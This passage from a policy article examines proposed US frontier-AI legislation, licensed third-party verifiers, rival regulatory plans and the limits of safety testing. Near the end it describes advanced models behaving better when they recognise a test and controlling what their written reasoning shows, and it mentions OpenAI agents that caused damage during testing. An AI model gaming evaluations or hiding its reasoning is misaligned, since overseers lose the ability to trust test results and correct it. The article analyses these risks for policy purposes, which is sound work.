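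A company would meet the bill's standard if the expected benefits of its model outweighed the catastrophic risk. Suppose a model should bring $500 billion in benefits but has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes. It would pass even if the company refused to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would halve the risk and so prevent $50 billion of expected harm. The operator of a British oil platform could not refuse such a safeguard, because it has to take every precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The Under Secretary could perhaps close part of this gap when setting minimum requirements for frameworks.

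The tiers also leave gaps. A laboratory with no products could spend $5 billion on a model and still need no framework or audit, because it would have no revenue. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods made training ten times more efficient, a developer could build a model as capable as today's largest ones without reaching the threshold.

The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for companies that refuse to hire a verifier, deny it access or fail to respond to its report. It sets no specific fine for rejecting the verifier's advice. But if the verifier thinks a catastrophe is imminent, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

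The Secretary could then order the company to stop developing, releasing or internally using the model. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, with renewals only if the Secretary finds that the danger continues. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could later challenge it in court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

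These powers would have allowed the government to intervene during testing, when OpenAI's agents did their damage. But a model can be dangerous long before a disaster is imminent, and during that time the company could ignore the verifier's reports. Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed verifiers, supports the bill but also wants the government to be able to act earlier.

In return, the bill would prevent states from imposing their own transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the bill's targets. States could still use general laws like those in the OpenAI suit, and their attorneys general could sign up to receive companies' reports and enforce parts of the federal law.

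For California, the exchange has some clear advantages. Companies would have to report incidents within three days instead of fifteen, whether or not anyone was hurt, and fines could grow daily. The risk is that a future administration enforces the law weakly and states can no longer pass a stronger one.

Congress has moved slowly. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte hoped in September 2026 that the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing on the bill in November, and he thought the House might vote in December on a package that included it. The wider draft the bill came from would also block, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models. That provision has drawn more opposition than any other part of the draft.

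### Licensing the inspectors instead of the companies

The bill requires verifiers to be licensed but developers only to register. The idea goes back to a 2019 proposal for "regulatory markets" in AI by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic. A government would set a required result, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every company would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and revoke the licences of those that failed.

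The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version in 2025. AI developers that joined a licensed private body and followed its standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users caused with their models. The FRONTIER Act makes verification compulsory for the largest developers and protects the verifiers, rather than the developers, from lawsuits.

Supporters argue that private verifiers can pay engineers more than an agency can, and can update their tests as models change. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for not writing detailed technical standards into law. A statute that named particular tests might be out of date before it took effect.

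Hadfield and Clark's scheme works best where the government can measure results. If it licensed private regulators for car safety, it could compare the crash rates of the cars that each one approved. It can't compare AI regulators by catastrophe rates, because no AI catastrophes have happened. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier can lose its licence if the models it approved were not safe enough, but officials would have to discover this through their own tests or from a disaster.

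The companies would also choose and pay their verifiers. This can go wrong, as it did with medical devices in Europe. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to approve its quality controls, then filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits in advance, and the implant maker's staff hid the evidence. By the time French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. The EU later required certifiers to make unannounced visits.

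The danger is greater when a verifier has few clients. Suppose it has n clients who pay equal fees. If it is strict with one of them, there is a chance p that the client will leave. If it is lenient, there is a chance q that the government will notice and revoke its licence, which would cost it every client. Strictness pays if

p < n × q

If p is 50 percent, the government has to notice more than one lenient assessment in eight when the verifier has four clients, and more than half when it has only one. Probably fewer than ten American companies are in the top tier, so a verifier could easily depend on one or two of them.

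Under the bill, verifiers would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't suppress it, and the company would have to publish a redacted version. The government could order extra assessments to check earlier findings, and congressional auditors would report every year on whether verifiers are independent. But nothing in the bill would stop a company from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one. In Gujarat, auditors became far more honest after the regulator assigned them at random and paid them from a central fund. The Under Secretary might be able to write similar rules, or Congress could put them in the bill.

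Another weakness is that victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for deaths and serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, and a verifier that followed the rules could not be guilty of that. The best argument for this protection is that few firms would enter the business if one mistake could ruin them. The protection changes little in the worst disasters, because a verifier worth $50 million could not pay anyway, but in smaller ones it removes the threat of a lawsuit, which might have made verifiers more careful.

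### The rival plans

Other proposals differ mainly in who would judge the danger and whether anyone could stop a company before it did harm.

| Proposal | Who would judge the danger | What could stop a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Self-policing, favoured by the Trump administration | The company and an auditor it hires | The company's own decision |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed verifier that the company hires | A temporary government order |
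| Government review (Gottheimer) | A public agency | An unfavourable review, if the law made it binding |
| Industry standards body (Hassabis) | A body modelled on FINRA | Sanctions from that body, if a law backed them |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers, some working inside the companies | A government power to block risky training |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Congress, in advance | A legal ban |

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants a government agency to review the most advanced models and says that private audits are not enough, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Unlike private auditors, an agency has no clients to lose, and it can use secret intelligence about weapons and hackers that they may never see. But it would need people who could earn far more at the companies they review. If it had too few, it would either delay safe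 models or depend on the companies' own staff, as the FAA did with Boeing.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers an industry standards body, which could draw on AI companies' experts and money. With only one such body, companies could not choose a more lenient one. But its members would be a few fierce competitors, who might write rules that suited them. Like FINRA, it would need legal backing and a public agency to oversee it.

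In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own inspectors at every American nuclear plant, which is a precedent for placing permanent evaluators at AI companies. These evaluators could watch training and internal use, which a test before release would come too late to cover. A legal waiting period would apply to every company, so none would lose customers to a rival that didn't wait. Anthropic gave that competition as a reason for dropping its own promise to pause, so its support for a common rule is consistent with its stated reasoning,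 although the rule would also suit a company already near the front of the field.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. The argument for a ban is strongest if a mistake could be irreversible and nobody knows how to make such systems safe. Delay would then mean giving up some benefits to avoid the risk of losing everything. Critics, including the magazine *Reason*, object that the bill's definitions would cover AI that people already use. Casar has also suggested a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

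President Donald Trump said in November that he didn't mind "guardrails" if they did not put the United States far behind China, but also that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". His administration relies mainly on the voluntary accord of September 2026. Its best argument is that a voluntary scheme can change within weeks, while a bad law may last for decades and slow medical and scientific discoveries. This argument is less convincing because the accord has no penalties and does not cover every leading developer.

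### Who gains from the rules

Opponents often say that the leading companies want regulation because it would keep out competitors. OpenAI's lobbyists have backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Amuse on X argues more specifically that if only three firms qualified as verifiers and each appointment took nine months, the shortage would work like a ban on new competitors.

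The FRONTIER Act's tiers partly address this concern. A start-up with little revenue would face few duties, and the most expensive duties would fall on the companies accused of wanting them. But a shortage of verifiers could still hurt a company that had just grown into the top tier, because established developers might already have hired the best verifiers. Large companies would also gain from replacing several state laws with one federal law. Still, a company's self-interest in a rule doesn't make the rule bad. American airlines wanted licences in 1926 partly to get rid of careless rivals, and passengers benefited too.

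Competition with China is a more serious objection. If Chinese developers are three months behind American ones, a 90-day wait could use up the whole lead. The wait might still be worthwhile for both countries if it kept American developers from making a careless mistake. China also has its own AI rules, which have required security assessments and registration for many public chatbots since 2023. But they are largely meant to control what chatbots tell people, so they may not slow the training of more capable models.

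Only an agreement covering both countries could remove the advantage of ignoring the rules. OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world might eventually need an international agency for superintelligence, similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Governments would need a way to slow development before an agency could enforce a limit.

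Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to control. The best ones come from China. A government can punish a domestic company that releases one, but it can't recall the copies, and a foreign developer may ignore that government. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would extend to modified versions of a restricted model. But they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly work with them, so someone abroad with no such ties who already had the weights could keep using them.

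Licensing the leading developers can still give defenders time to prepare. If open models reach a dangerous ability six months after the closed ones, defenders have six months to repair software or improve DNA screening, though the delay would achieve little unless someone does that work.

### Can a regulator measure the danger?

A regulator can measure some dangerous abilities fairly well. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, builds simulated company networks and records whether a model can break into them. As with the pressure test for steam boilers, testers learn what the model can do in a setting where it should cause no harm.

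It is much harder to measure whether a model will use an ability against its developer's wishes, because a model, unlike a boiler, may behave better when it recognises a test. In December 2026 the institute reported that the most advanced models were becoming harder to oversee. They solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and they can better control what their written reasoning shows. The institute doesn't think other methods can yet fully replace reading that reasoning.

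Suppose 10 out of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 9 of them without rejecting any safe ones. Of the 91 models that pass, only 1 is dangerous, so passing is good evidence of safety. If the dangerous models usually recognise the test and it catches only 2, then 98 pass and 8 of those are dangerous. The regulator's certificate is then very weak evidence of safety, but the public may trust it just as much.

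This uncertainty is an argument for licensing as well as against it. A licence requirement would keep a model whose safety is in doubt off the market until its maker had better evidence, which could take years to produce or might never exist. A legislature therefore has to decide who should bear the consequences of the uncertainty. It could require strong evidence only for models already shown to be capable of great damage, and allow weaker ones onto the market after ordinary tests.

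Regulators can also check many precautions without knowing how dangerous a model is. They can try to steal its weights, look for ways out of a test environment, and find out whether anyone responds when a monitor raises an alarm. An inspector who could not predict what OpenAI's agents would do next might still have noticed that they were not really isolated from one another.
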